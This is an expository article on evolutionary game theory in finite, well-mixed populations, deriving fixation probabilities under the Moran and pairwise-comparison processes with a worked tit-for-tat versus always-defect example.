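# Fixation and the conditions for cooperation to be favoured by selection in finite, well-mixed populations

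## What changes when a population of players is finite?

Evolutionary game theory studies populations whose members play games against one another and in which strategies that earn more tend to spread. John Maynard Smith and George Price founded the subject in the 1970s. Traulsen and Hauert (2009), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, distinguish two interpretations. In the genetic interpretation, payoff is reproductive success and offspring inherit their parents' strategies. In the cultural interpretation, strategies spread because people imitate those who do well. The mathematics is largely the same for both.

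For a long time most theorists assumed infinitely many players. Individual luck then averages out, and a differential equation describes how the share of each strategy changes. Real populations are finite, so luck matters. If no new variants arise, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population, which population geneticists call fixation. A theory of finite populations therefore studies how likely a given strategy is to take over and how long that takes. Molina and Earn (2021), in *On inferring evolutionary stability in finite populations*, point out that infinite-population models are still very widely used although they can account for population size and the selection process only to a limited extent, so it is important to know when their predictions hold in finite populations.

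The difference between finite and infinite populations has attracted most interest in the study of cooperation, because a lone cooperator among defectors cannot spread in the infinite model. The populations here are well mixed, meaning that every individual is equally likely to interact with, and to replace, every other, so cooperators have no neighbourhoods or family groups in which to find each other.

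### Two games of cooperation

Two strategies, A and B, give four possible payoffs. Each entry below is what the player named on the left earns.

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | a | b |
| **B** | c | d |

In games about cooperation, A is the cooperative strategy and B is defection. The simplest such game is the donation form of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, which *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) takes as standard. A cooperator pays a cost k to give the other player a benefit v, where v > k. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. The payoffs are then a = v − k, b = −k, c = v and d = 0. Against a cooperator, a defector earns v and a cooperator earns v − k. Against a defector, a defector earns 0 and a cooperator earns −k. Defection is therefore better by k whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation.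 Yet two cooperators do better than two defectors, earning v − k each instead of 0.

Repeating the game changes the payoffs. Suppose two players who meet play n rounds on average. In each round, mutual cooperation pays R to each player and mutual defection pays P to each, while a defector facing a cooperator gets T and the cooperator gets S, with T > R > P > S. Let A be tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move, and let B be always-defect. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, so a = Rn. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector cooperates in the first round and defects from then on, so b = S + P(n − 1). The defector exploits only that first round, so c = T + P(n − 1). Two defectors each earn d = Pn.

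Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues, in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*, work with R = 3, T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0. With n = 10 rounds these values give

a = 30, b = 9, c = 14, d = 10,

and this matrix is the running example from here on. Tit-for-tat is now the best reply to itself, since 30 exceeds 14, and always-defect is the best reply to itself, since 10 exceeds 9. The first of these inequalities needs enough rounds: n must exceed (T − P)/(R − P), which is 2 here. With fewer, defection dominates as it does in the one-shot game. The cooperator of the running example is thus a conditional one, and the help that reciprocity gives is already inside the matrix. The population itself remains well mixed.

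### The infinite population

Let x be the share of A players. In an infinite population the average payoffs are ax + b(1 − x) for an A player and cx + d(1 − x) for a B player. The replicator equation, the standard model of selection in this setting, makes the growth rate of each strategy's share equal to its average payoff minus the average payoff of the whole population. For two strategies it comes down to

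dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(a − c)x + (b − d)(1 − x)].

The square bracket is the average payoff of A minus that of B, and its sign alone determines whether A grows or shrinks. Setting it to zero gives the interior equilibrium, the share of A at which both strategies earn the same:

x* = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

This share lies strictly between 0 and 1 only in two of the four kinds of game.

| Kind of game | Condition | Fate of an infinite population |
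|---|---|---|
| Dominance | a > c and b > d (or both reversed) | A (or B) grows from any mixture |
| Coexistence | a < c and b > d | the share of A settles at x* |
| Coordination | a > c and b < d | A grows above x* and shrinks below it |
| Neutrality | a = c and b = d | the share of A stays where it is |

The donation game is a case of dominance, because the bracket equals −k at every x. Coexistence is typical of Hawk-Dove, a game about fighting over a resource, in which aggressive hawks do well among peaceable doves and badly among other hawks. Ficici and Pollack's *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies* studies a version in which hawks earn −25 against hawks and 50 against doves, while doves earn 0 against hawks and 15 against doves. The formula gives a stable hawk share of 7/12.

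The running example is a coordination game. Its bracket is 17x − 1, so x* = 1/17, or about 5.9 per cent. Tit-for-tat takes over if it starts at 7 per cent and dwindles away if it starts at 5 per cent. Theorists call x* an invasion barrier in such a game. The barrier here is low, and crossing it eventually triples the payoff per head, from 10 in a population of defectors to 30 in a population of tit-for-tat players. But a lone cooperator in an infinite population has a share of zero. It earns 9 while the defectors around it earn 10, so selection removes it. Nowak and colleagues note that the traditional solutions were for several cooperators to arise at once or for them to arise in spatial clusters, but a well-mixed population has no spatial clusters.

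### What finiteness adds

In a population of N = 100 playing the same game, where i is the number of A players, a single tit-for-tat player (i = 1) earns 9 on average. The 99 defectors earn slightly more than 10, because each has one tit-for-tat player among its 99 possible partners. In the Moran process, one individual reproduces at each step, with a probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces an individual chosen at random. When the number of tit-for-tat players next changes, it rises to two with probability 9/(9 + 10.04), or about 47 per cent, and falls to zero with probability 53 per cent. Selection therefore works only slightly against the cooperator. A short run of luck, which cannot occur in the infinite population, could bring the number of tit-for-tat players to eight. At that point tit-for-tat earns more than defection, and selection begins to favour it.

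How strongly selection biases which strategy takes over depends on how much the game affects reproduction. This is usually measured by the intensity of selection, w. Fitness is 1 − w + w times the payoff, so the game has no effect at w = 0, and fitness equals payoff at w = 1. Nowak and colleagues observe that w cancels out of the infinite-population dynamics. In an infinite population, w can change the speed of the process but not its outcome, while in a finite population it changes a strategy's probability of fixation.

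A finite population can also lose a strategy permanently. Under the replicator equation, a losing strategy's share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, so the strategy could recover if conditions changed. In a population of 100, the number of cooperators can fall from one to none, and without mutation cooperation cannot return because there are no cooperators left to copy.

This process can be described as a Markov chain, a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state, here i. Without mutation, the chain has two absorbing states, i = 0 and i = N, which it can enter but never leave. Between them, i changes at random, and selection makes changes in one direction more likely. If neither strategy has an advantage, i changes by chance alone, which is called neutral drift. In the infinite model, neutrality leaves the proportions of the strategies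 unchanged, but in a finite population one strategy still eventually takes over. Neutral drift is the baseline for measuring the effect of selection. By symmetry, each of the N individuals is equally likely to become the ancestor of the entire future population, so a single neutral mutant takes over with probability 1/N.

A less obvious change has nothing to do with chance. Nobody plays against himself. With i players using A, an A player has i − 1 possible partners of its own kind and N − i of the other, while a B player has i partners who use A and N − i − 1 who use B. The two strategies therefore face slightly different sets of opponents, and the payoff difference h_i, the average payoff of an A player minus that of a B player, becomes

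h_i = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i) − ci − d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).

In the running example this is (17i − N − 20)/(N − 1). For N = 100, tit-for-tat needs eight players to be ahead, whereas the infinite-population barrier of 1/17 would give six. The effect is easier to see in the donation game, where h_i = −k − v/(N − 1) for every i. The first term is the cost of giving. The second arises because a cooperator gives to everyone but itself, which raises the average payoff of its competitors. This second term equals the whole gift, v, when N = 2 and shrinks towards zero as N grows.

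Selection therefore depends on how much a player earns relative to the others, and in a small population a player can improve its relative position by lowering the others' payoffs. Suppose that, instead of making a gift, a player gives up k of its own payoff to reduce its partner's by v, which biologists call spite. The payoff difference is then v/(N − 1) − k, which is positive whenever N is smaller than 1 + v/k.

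The effect can reverse dominance. Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues (2004), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations*, give the example a = 3.1, b = 1.02, c = 3, d = 1. Strategy A narrowly dominates here, and in an infinite population it wins from any starting point. In a population of 21 or fewer, however, a B player earns more than an A player at every possible mixture, because partners who use A yield about three times the payoff of partners who use B, and each A player has one fewer A partner than a B player does. A earns more at every mixture, as the infinite model predicts, only when N is at least 102.

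### Origins of the finite-population models

The chance element came from population genetics. Sewall Wright and R. A. Fisher had modelled a population that is replaced all at once in each generation. *Random processes in genetics* (Moran, 1958) let births and deaths occur individually, so that generations overlap, and gave an exact solution for the distribution of the number of copies of a gene when mutation runs in both directions. Moran's model did not include games. Game theory was applied to finite populations later, in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988). Maynard Smith had defined an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) for infinite populations, as one that a small number of mutants cannot invade. Schaffer generalised the definition to finite populations and found that an ESS player behaves spitefully, and more so in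 smaller populations. Schaffer analysed equilibrium and stability without explicitly modelling a random process of birth and death.

Economists came to finite populations by asking which of several equilibria a society would settle on. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993) modelled a finite group that moves towards whichever strategy is currently more successful, while recurring mutations disturb it. They showed that in two-strategy coordination games with large populations, this process selects the risk-dominant equilibrium, the one with the larger basin of attraction. A is risk-dominant when x* < 1/2, a condition tit-for-tat easily meets in the running example. In Young's *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), players from a large finite population choose the best reply to a sample of past play and occasionally make mistakes. When mistakes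 are very rare, one convention typically prevails almost all of the time. Both models describe the long run under recurring mutation rather than starting from the fate of one mutant.

In the late 1990s, researchers disputed whether the infinite model was useful for finite populations at all. *On the instability of evolutionary stable strategies* (Fogel, Fogel and Andrews, 1997) reported simulations suggesting that an ESS may explain a finite population's behaviour poorly even under conditions close to those of the theory. *On the Instability of Evolutionary Stable Strategies in Small Populations* (Fogel, 1998) extended the finding to small populations under relatively weak selection. The simulations used the Hawk-Dove game, and populations that started at the predicted mixture moved away from it.

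Ficici and Pollack replied in 2000 that the method of selection caused much of the trouble. Some of the simulations had replaced the worse-scoring half of the population with copies of the better-scoring half. If hawks make up between 50 per cent and 7/12 of the population, they score higher than doves and fill the upper half, so the next generation is all hawks. That would happen in an infinite population too. Other runs had used reproduction in proportion to payoff but had excluded self-interaction, which for 60 players moves the point of equal payoffs from 58.3 per cent hawks to 59.4 per cent. In their own simulations, Ficici and Pollack allowed self-interaction and kept reproduction proportional to payoff. In a hundred runs of 2,000 generations, the average share of hawks was 57.8 per cent in populations of 60 and 58.3 per cent in populations of 900. The deviation from 7/12 was statistically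 significant at every size they tried, but tiny.

They seem to have been right on the narrow point. But their Markov chain has all-hawks and all-doves as absorbing states, and they acknowledge that the population must reach one of these in infinite time. They were wrong to treat the steady average they observed as a good approximation to that limit. The limiting share of hawks is the probability of ending with hawks alone, whereas the simulations measured the population while both strategies survived.

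In two 2004 papers, Nowak, Sasaki, Taylor and Fudenberg combined the genetic and game-theoretic lines of work. They added payoffs that depend on the mix of strategies to Moran's process of single births and deaths, and solved for the probability that one mutant takes over. One paper, by Taylor and colleagues, classified the possible combinations of invasion and takeover for any two strategies. The other, by Nowak and colleagues, found that a single tit-for-tat player in a population of always-defect players can be more likely to take over than a neutral mutant, even though it earns less than every defector at first.

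## How does a birth-and-death chain turn a game into a probability of takeover?

A single tit-for-tat player can be more likely than a neutral mutant to take over a population of defectors. This finding rests on an exact calculation that uses the rules for how the population changes in one step to find the probability that everyone eventually plays tit-for-tat. The calculation applies to any two strategies A and B in a population of fixed size N.

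### The Moran process with payoffs from a game

Let i again be the number of A players. Nowak and colleagues introduced a version of the Moran process in which each step runs as follows.

1. Every individual plays the game with each of the other N − 1 individuals, and its payoff is the average over these games. An A player earns [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)]/(N − 1), and a B player earns [ci + d(N − i − 1)]/(N − 1).
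2. Fitness is 1 − w + w times the payoff, as before. Call it f_i for an A player and g_i for a B player.
3. One individual reproduces, and each individual's chance of being the parent is proportional to its fitness. Traulsen and Hauert compare this to a roulette wheel on which fitter individuals have larger fields.
4. One individual dies, with the same chance for everyone, including the parent. The offspring, which has its parent's strategy, takes the empty place.

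The number of A players rises by one if an A player reproduces and a B player dies. Call the probability of this U_i, for "up". It falls by one if a B player reproduces and an A player dies, which has probability D_i, for "down". Since the total fitness of the population is i f_i + (N − i)g_i,

U_i = [i f_i/(i f_i + (N − i)g_i)] × (N − i)/N,

D_i = [(N − i)g_i/(i f_i + (N − i)g_i)] × i/N.

With the remaining probability, 1 − U_i − D_i, the parent and the individual that dies use the same strategy, so i does not change.

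In the running example with N = 3, w = 1 and one tit-for-tat player, tit-for-tat has fitness 9 and each of the two defectors has fitness 12, for a total of 33. The tit-for-tat player reproduces with probability 9/33 and a defector dies with probability 2/3, so U_1 = 0.182. A defector reproduces with probability 24/33 and the tit-for-tat player dies with probability 1/3, so D_1 = 0.242. The number of tit-for-tat players stays the same with the remaining probability, 0.576.

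Most of these quantities cancel when D_i is divided by U_i. Both contain the total fitness, the population size and the product i(N − i), because a change in either direction needs one individual of each kind, one to reproduce and one to die. What remains is the ratio of the two fitnesses:

q_i = D_i/U_i = g_i/f_i.

The numbers of A and B players therefore affect q_i only through the payoffs. When i changes, it rises with probability 1/(1 + q_i). Taylor and colleagues take payoffs directly as fitness, which corresponds to w = 1, and use total payoffs instead of averages. Using totals doesn't change the fitness ratio, because it multiplies both fitnesses by N − 1.

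### From single steps to a takeover

Let φ_i be the probability that A eventually takes over when i individuals use it now. Two values are known from the start: φ_0 = 0, because nobody is left to pass A on, and φ_N = 1. From any state in between, the next step leads to i + 1, to i − 1 or nowhere, so φ_i is an average of the chances in those three states:

φ_i = U_i φ_(i+1) + D_i φ_(i−1) + (1 − U_i − D_i)φ_i.

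Subtracting φ_i from both sides and rearranging gives

U_i(φ_(i+1) − φ_i) = D_i(φ_i − φ_(i−1)).

This is an equation about differences between neighbouring states. Write y_i = φ_i − φ_(i−1) for what the i-th A player adds to the chance of a takeover. The equation then becomes

y_(i+1) = q_i y_i.

Each difference is thus the previous one multiplied by a known ratio. The first, y_1 = φ_1 − φ_0 = φ_1, is the fixation probability of a single A player, ρ_A. The next two are y_2 = q_1 ρ_A and y_3 = q_1q_2 ρ_A, and the last is y_N = q_1q_2⋯q_(N−1) ρ_A.

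To find ρ_A itself, add up all the differences. In the sum (φ_1 − φ_0) + (φ_2 − φ_1) + … + (φ_N − φ_(N−1)), every term except the two outermost appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Such a sum is said to telescope, and here it shrinks to φ_N − φ_0 = 1. Hence ρ_A(1 + q_1 + q_1q_2 + … + q_1q_2⋯q_(N−1)) = 1, and

ρ_A = 1/(1 + q_1 + q_1q_2 + … + q_1q_2⋯q_(N−1)), with q_i = g_i/f_i.

The literature usually writes the denominator as 1 + Σ Π g_i/f_i, where the product runs from i = 1 to m and the sum from m = 1 to N − 1. For a start with i players of A, adding only the first i differences gives

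φ_i = ρ_A(1 + q_1 + q_1q_2 + … + q_1q_2⋯q_(i−1)).

The fixation probability of a single B player in a population of A players, ρ_B, needs no new derivation. One B player among N − 1 A players is the state i = N − 1, and B takes over from there exactly when A does not. So ρ_B = 1 − φ_(N−1), which is the last difference, y_N. Dividing it by ρ_A gives

ρ_B/ρ_A = q_1q_2⋯q_(N−1).

In the formula for ρ_A, the ratio q_1 appears in every term after the first, while q_(N−1) appears only in the last. The success of a single A player therefore depends most on what happens while A is rare. The comparison of ρ_A with ρ_B gives every stage of the takeover equal weight, because each ratio appears in it once.

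These formulas depend only on the ratios. Steps in which nothing changes delay the outcome without affecting it, so two processes with the same ratios can have equal fixation probabilities but very different fixation times. The derivation also requires i to change by at most one per step, so it fails for the Wright-Fisher process, which replaces a whole generation at each step and can therefore skip states.

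### Ratios that stay constant

If neither strategy has an advantage, every q_i is 1. The denominator is then a sum of N ones, so ρ_A = ρ_B = 1/N and φ_i = i/N, which agrees with the symmetry argument.

Population geneticists often assume instead that A always has r times the fitness of B, whatever the mixture. Taylor and colleagues write this as a game with a = b = r and c = d = 1. Every q_i is then 1/r, the denominator is the geometric series 1 + 1/r + 1/r² + … + 1/r^(N−1), and its sum gives

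ρ_A = (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N) and ρ_B = (1 − r)/(1 − r^N).

With r = 1.1 and N = 100, a single A player takes over with probability 0.091. This is about nine times the neutral value of 0.01, but a mutant with a permanent 10 per cent advantage still disappears in ten cases out of eleven. A larger population would barely change this probability, since ρ_A approaches 1 − 1/r as N grows. A single B player in the same population takes over about seven times in a million.

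### Tit-for-tat in populations of three and four

In a game, the ratios usually change with i. The table lists every ratio for the running example (a = 30, b = 9, c = 14, d = 10) at w = 1, for N = 3 and then N = 4. For example, when a population of four has two tit-for-tat players, each meets the other tit-for-tat player and two defectors and averages (30 + 9 + 9)/3 = 16, while each defector averages (14 + 14 + 10)/3 = 12.67.

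| N | i | f_i (tit-for-tat) | g_i (always-defect) | q_i = g_i/f_i | product q_1⋯q_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 12 | 1.333 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 2 | 19.5 | 14 | 0.718 | 0.957 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 11.33 | 1.259 | 1.259 |
| 4 | 2 | 16 | 12.67 | 0.792 | 0.997 |
| 4 | 3 | 23 | 14 | 0.609 | 0.607 |

For N = 3,

ρ_A = 1/(1 + 1.333 + 0.957) = 0.304 and ρ_B = 0.957 × 0.304 = 0.291.

Both are below the neutral value of 1/3. They need not add up to 1, because they belong to different starting populations, one with a single tit-for-tat player and one with a single defector. For N = 4,

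ρ_A = 1/(1 + 1.259 + 0.997 + 0.607) = 0.259 and ρ_B = 0.607 × 0.259 = 0.157.

Here tit-for-tat is slightly above the neutral value of 1/4 and always-defect is well below it.

The intensity of selection, w, changes the ratios and therefore the fixation probability. At w = 0.1, a lone tit-for-tat player in a population of three has fitness 0.9 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 and each defector has 2.1, so q_1 is 1.167, compared with 1.333 at w = 1. The fixation probability of tit-for-tat is then 0.322, between the neutral value of 0.333 and 0.304 at w = 1. In a population of four, it rises from 0.250 at w = 0 to 0.262 at w = 0.1, then falls to 0.259 at w = 1. Nowak and colleagues note that as w increases, Nρ_A can rise, fall, or rise and then fall.

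For N = 100 and w = 1, the same calculation gives ratios above 1 as long as there are at most seven tit-for-tat players, and the running product rises to 1.46. The product then shrinks quickly, and terms beyond the fortieth add almost nothing to the denominator. The denominator is about 23.9, so a single tit-for-tat player takes over with probability 0.042. A single defector among 99 tit-for-tat players takes over with probability on the order of 10^(−20), because it must pass through more than ninety states in which tit-for-tat earns more.

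The formula is exact but hard to read. Ferreira and Neves (2018) recall in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies* that the population geneticist Warren Ewens called it "unwieldy". The condition ρ_A > 1/N leads to polynomials whose degree grows with N, which is why so many results in this field concern the limit of weak selection.

Computing a particular fixation probability is easy. Hindersin, Wu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Computation and Simulation of Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* that a program needs to evaluate only N − 1 ratios if it stores the running product, compared with N(N − 1)/2 if it starts each product afresh. Under very strong selection, however, individual ratios may become too large or too small for ordinary computer arithmetic. The paper gives an example with a population of 20 in which one ratio is about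 10^84.

### Copying by pairwise comparison

Under the linear rule for fitness, 1 − w + w(payoff), negative payoffs limit how strong selection can be, because fitness must be positive. In the donation game a lone cooperator earns −k, so w must be below 1/(1 + k). Fixation probabilities also depend on the level of payoffs, not only on the differences between them. Adding 100 to every payoff in the running example leaves the incentives unchanged, but for N = 3 and w = 1 it moves the fixation probability of tit-for-tat from 0.304 to 0.332, close to the neutral value of 1/3. This happens because the larger payoffs bring the fitness ratios closer to 1, for example from 12/9 to 112/109.

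Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, proposed a process without these restrictions. Two individuals meet at random, and one of them may adopt the other's strategy. The probability that it does so is

1/(1 + exp[−w(payoff of the other − own payoff)]).

This expression is the Fermi function of statistical physics, and the model is known as the pairwise-comparison process or Fermi process. In *Pairwise Comparison and Selection Temperature in Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, Traulsen, Pacheco and Nowak (2007) credit the function to earlier work by Blume (1993) and by Szabó and Tőke (1998). If both individuals earn the same, the probability of copying is 1/2. With w = 1, it is 0.73 if the other individual earns one unit more and 0.27 if it earns one unit less, so individuals sometimes copy a strategy that does worse. In this process w can be any number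 from zero upwards, and when it is very large, individuals almost always copy a better strategy and almost never copy a worse one.

The number of A players can change only if an A player and a B player meet, and i again moves by at most one:

U_i = (i/N)((N − i)/N)/(1 + exp[−w h_i]),

D_i = (i/N)((N − i)/N)/(1 + exp[w h_i]),

where h_i is the payoff difference, A minus B. Dividing D_i by U_i leaves

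q_i = exp(−w h_i).

Everything derived above now applies with these ratios. The advantage is that a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so q_1q_2⋯q_m = exp[−w(h_1 + h_2 + … + h_m)]. Moreover, h_i changes by the same amount with each additional A player, so the sum in the exponent is m times the average of its first and last terms, m(h_1 + h_m)/2. Therefore

ρ_A = 1/(1 + Σ exp[−w m(h_1 + h_m)/2]), with the sum running from m = 1 to N − 1.

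For the comparison of the two strategies no sum remains at all. Putting the payoffs into h_1 and h_(N−1) gives

ρ_A/ρ_B = exp(w[(a − d)(N − 2) + (b − c)N]/2),

which is exact at every intensity of selection.

A given w can produce different fixation probabilities in the two processes. For the running example with N = 3, h_1 = 9 − 12 = −3 and h_2 = 19.5 − 14 = 5.5. At w = 1 the Fermi process gives ρ_A = 1/(1 + exp(3) + exp(−2.5)) = 0.047, compared with 0.304 in the Moran process. The Moran process depends on the ratio of 12 to 9, so the first change in the number of tit-for-tat players is upwards with probability 0.43. The Fermi process depends on the difference of 3, which makes that probability only 0.047. At w = 0.1 the two fixation probabilities are close, 0.320 and 0.322. Traulsen and colleagues show that both ratios are approximately 1 − w h_i when w is small, so the processes have nearly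 the same fixation probabilities under weak selection. Papers also differ in whether they average or add up payoffs. The 2006 paper adds them up, so the same value for selection intensity makes selection N − 1 times as strong there as it does here.

The ratio g_i/f_i is also exp(−w h_i) in the Moran process used by Hindersin and colleagues, where fitness is exp(w × payoff) instead of a linear function of payoff. An imitation process and this Moran process can therefore have identical fixation probabilities at any w, although their single-step probabilities, and hence their fixation times, differ.

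The formula becomes simplest when the payoff difference is the same in every mixture, which requires a − c = b − d. Game theorists call this condition equal gains from switching. With h_i = h for all i, the ratios are constant and the geometric series returns:

φ_i = (1 − exp[−w h i])/(1 − exp[−w h N]).

A game of this kind is equivalent to constant selection with relative fitness r = exp(w h). The donation game is the standard example, with h = −k − v/(N − 1). With k = 1, v = 3 and N = 100, h is −1.03. At w = 0.01, a single cooperator takes over with probability 0.0057, a little more than half the neutral value of 0.01. At w = 0.1, the probability is about 3.6 in a million. A lone unconditional cooperator therefore has some chance of taking over in the Fermi process at any finite w, but that chance falls rapidly as selection gets stronger.

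For other games, the sum for ρ_A has no such short form, but Traulsen and colleagues found a good approximation by replacing it with an integral. It uses the error function, erf, which measures the area under a bell curve. Let s = (a − b − c + d)/(N − 1) be the amount by which h_i rises with each additional A player. In the notation used here, their result is

φ_i ≈ [erf(z_i) − erf(z_0)]/[erf(z_N) − erf(z_0)], with z_i = h_i √(w/(2s)),

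where the formula for h_i also supplies the values at i = 0 and i = N. If s is negative, the square root is imaginary, but the imaginary unit cancels and the probability is an ordinary number. The error is of order 1/N². Traulsen and colleagues compared the formula with 10,000 simulated runs for each starting point in a population of 20 and found excellent agreement. Even for three players in the running example, at w = 0.1, it gives 0.321 where the exact value is 0.320.

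In the approximation for a coordination game, φ_i is a straight line from 0 to 1 under neutrality. As the strength of selection w grows, the line becomes a step at the invasion barrier, so groups of A players below the barrier almost always vanish and groups above it almost always take over. In the Moran process with linear fitness, the transition stayed smooth even at w = 1 in the examples that Traulsen and colleagues studied.

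### Three or more strategies

With two strategies, a single number describes the population, so the possible states lie on a line. With a third strategy, C, describing the state takes two numbers, the number of A players and the number of B players, and the possible states form a triangular grid. The corners are populations with one strategy, and the edges are populations with two. From any point inside the grid, the Moran process can move to six neighbours, because a player of any of the three strategies can replace a player of either of the others.

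The probability that A takes over from a given state is still a weighted average of the probabilities in the six neighbouring states. On a line, the equation for a state contains only two differences in takeover probability, one on each side, so the left one determines the right one. On the grid it contains six, and knowing one does not determine the rest, so there is no single chain of differences to add up.

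The remaining option is to solve the equations for all interior states at once. Ferreira and Neves count (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 of them, which is 3 for a population of four and 4,851 for a population of 100. The two-strategy formula gives the values on the edges, where one strategy is missing. Ferreira and Neves also prove that the system always has exactly one solution. An average lies between the lowest and highest values that enter it, so the highest and lowest probabilities must occur on the edges. If two solutions existed, their difference would be zero on every edge and therefore zero everywhere.

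Ferreira and Neves also derived bounds on the fixation probability that do not require solving the system. They used the same random numbers to run a three-strategy process and a suitably chosen two-strategy chain, so that the number of A players in the first never falls below the number in the second. The fixation probability in the chain is then a lower bound for A, and an upper bound follows in the same way. For example, if the fitnesses of A, B and C are fixed at 1.2, 1.1 and 1, a single A player in a population of 100 does worst when all the others use B and best when they all use C, so its chance of takeover lies between 0.083 and 0.167 for any mixture of B and C. For games, the bounds work well when the population is close to a strategy that is strictly the best reply to itself, and less well when it is close to one that selection drives it away from.

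General formulas are still lacking, but Braga, Wardil and Martinez-Garcia (2026), in *Fixation probabilities for multi-allele Moran dynamics with weak selection*, derived approximate ones for large populations under weak selection. They treat the strategies' shares as continuous and calculate how weak selection shifts the neutral result, in which each strategy's chance of takeover equals its starting share. When fitness is a polynomial in the shares, as it is in ordinary games, the correction is also a polynomial. For three strategies with linear payoffs, finding it requires at most nine coefficients per strategy, regardless of population size.

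If fitnesses are constant, the correction is N/2 times the strategy's starting share times the amount by which its fitness exceeds the population average. Pairwise contests therefore do not determine the outcome. In a population of 100 where half have fitness 1.002 and half have 1.004, the less fit type takes over with probability 0.475, less than its share of 0.5. If these two types and a third with fitness 0.996 each make up a third of the population, the type with fitness 1.002 is above the average, and its probability of takeover is 0.356, more than its share of 0.333. It gains from the presence of the weaker type, although it still loses ground to the stronger one. When selection is not weak, the full system of equations or a simulation is still necessary.

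## Why must one strategy disappear even when selection maintains a mixture?

In a finite population without mutation, one of the two strategies eventually disappears with probability 1, even in a coexistence game, where selection favours whichever strategy is rare. The formulas for the probability of takeover assume this. For example, it holds in the game where a player earns 1 against its own strategy and 2 against the other (a = d = 1, b = c = 2), so that x* = 1/2.

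### Why the loss is certain

Suppose that the number of A players can either rise or fall in every mixed state, so every U_i and D_i is positive. This holds in the Moran process if all fitnesses are positive, and in the Fermi process at any finite w. The proof then has three steps.

1. From a state with i A players, N − i increases in a row produce a population of A players only. The chance of this run is U_i U_(i+1)⋯U_(N−1), which may be tiny but is positive.
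2. There are only N − 1 mixed states, so one of these chances is the smallest. Call it δ. From any mixed state, the population reaches a boundary within N steps with probability at least δ.
3. If the population is still mixed after N steps, the same argument applies to the next N. The chance that it is still mixed after kN steps is therefore at most (1 − δ)^k, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

The payoffs affect the size of δ but cannot make it zero. In a coexistence game, δ can be extremely small, so one strategy can take an extremely long time to disappear.

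In the example with N = 4 and w = 1, the Moran process has U_1 = 1/4, D_1 = 1/6 and U_2 = D_2 = 1/4, and the probabilities with three A players mirror those with one. A population with two A players loses a strategy within two steps with probability 2 × 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/12. A population with one or three A players loses a strategy in a single step with probability 1/6. Any mixed population therefore has at least a 1/12 chance of losing a strategy within two steps, so the chance of remaining mixed for 100 steps is at most (11/12)^50, about 1.3 per cent.

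Zhou and Qian (2011), in *Fixation, transient landscape and diffusion's dilemma in stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that the Wright-Fisher process has the same property. The proof is even shorter for this process because a whole generation can inherit one strategy at once.

The assumption of positive probabilities matters because the mixture is lost only through steps against selection, however unlikely they are. As w goes to infinity in the Fermi process, individuals stop copying strategies that earn less. In a coexistence game, the number of A players then cannot fall while A earns more or rise while B earns more, so the mixture is permanent even in a small population.

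### How chance overcomes selection

With N = 100 in the same game, selection favours neither strategy when there are 50 A players. When there are only 10, an A player earns 1.91 and a B player 1.10, so the next change in the number of A players is an increase with probability 0.63 and a decrease with probability 0.37. When one A player is left, the next change eliminates A with probability 0.34. Single steps against selection are therefore common. But to lose A from an even mixture, the population needs 50 more decreases than increases, and selection usually pushes the number of A players back towards 50 long before that.

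Zhou and Qian picture the mixture as the bottom of a valley, with the boundaries at the top of the slopes. Selection moves the population downhill and chance occasionally moves it uphill. The population can climb partway and return many times, but once it reaches a boundary, it stays there.

### From single steps to the replicator equation

How far chance scatters the population depends on N. Let x = i/N be the share of A, and let one unit of time be N steps. Write U(x) and D(x) for U_i and D_i, which much of the literature calls T+ and T−. In one step x rises by 1/N with probability U(x) and falls by 1/N with probability D(x). The average change per step is (U − D)/N, and over N steps this adds up to

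U(x) − D(x), the drift term.

The average squared change per step is (U + D)/N², which over N steps adds up to

[U(x) + D(x)]/N, the diffusion term.

Physicists use "drift" for the systematic part, but Traulsen and Hauert warn that biologists use it for the random part, as in neutral drift.

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, obtained both terms from the balance of probability in each state. The probability of having i A players increases through arrivals from i − 1 and i + 1 and decreases through departures. If N is large, the probabilities in neighbouring states are nearly equal, and an expansion in powers of 1/N gives an equation for the probability density p(x, t):

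∂p/∂t = −∂/∂x[(U − D)p] + (1/2N) ∂²/∂x²[(U + D)p].

This is a Fokker-Planck equation. Its first term moves the distribution in the direction of selection and its second term widens it. A single population follows the matching random equation

dx = (U − D)dt + √[(U + D)/N] dB,

where dB stands for the increments of Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement. The random term vanishes at x = 0 and x = 1, so both boundaries remain absorbing.

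As N grows with w fixed, the random term shrinks like 1/√N and leaves dx/dt = U − D. In the Moran process this is

dx/dt = w x(1 − x)h(x)/(average fitness),

where h(x) is the payoff difference in an infinite population. Theorists call this the adjusted replicator equation. Traulsen and colleagues got the standard replicator equation, apart from a constant factor in its speed, from a rule under which the chance of copying rises linearly with the payoff difference. For the Fermi process, U − D is x(1 − x) times the hyperbolic tangent of w h(x)/2. The three expressions always have the same sign as h(x), so they differ in speed but agree on x* and on its stability.

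That agreement can fail when two populations play against each other. Traulsen and colleagues studied a conflict between males and females in which each strategy of one sex favours a different strategy in the other. The standard replicator equation predicts endless cycles around a mixture. Under the linear copying rule, finite populations of every size instead spiral outwards to the boundaries. Under the Moran process, populations below a critical size also spiral outwards, but larger ones approach the mixture.

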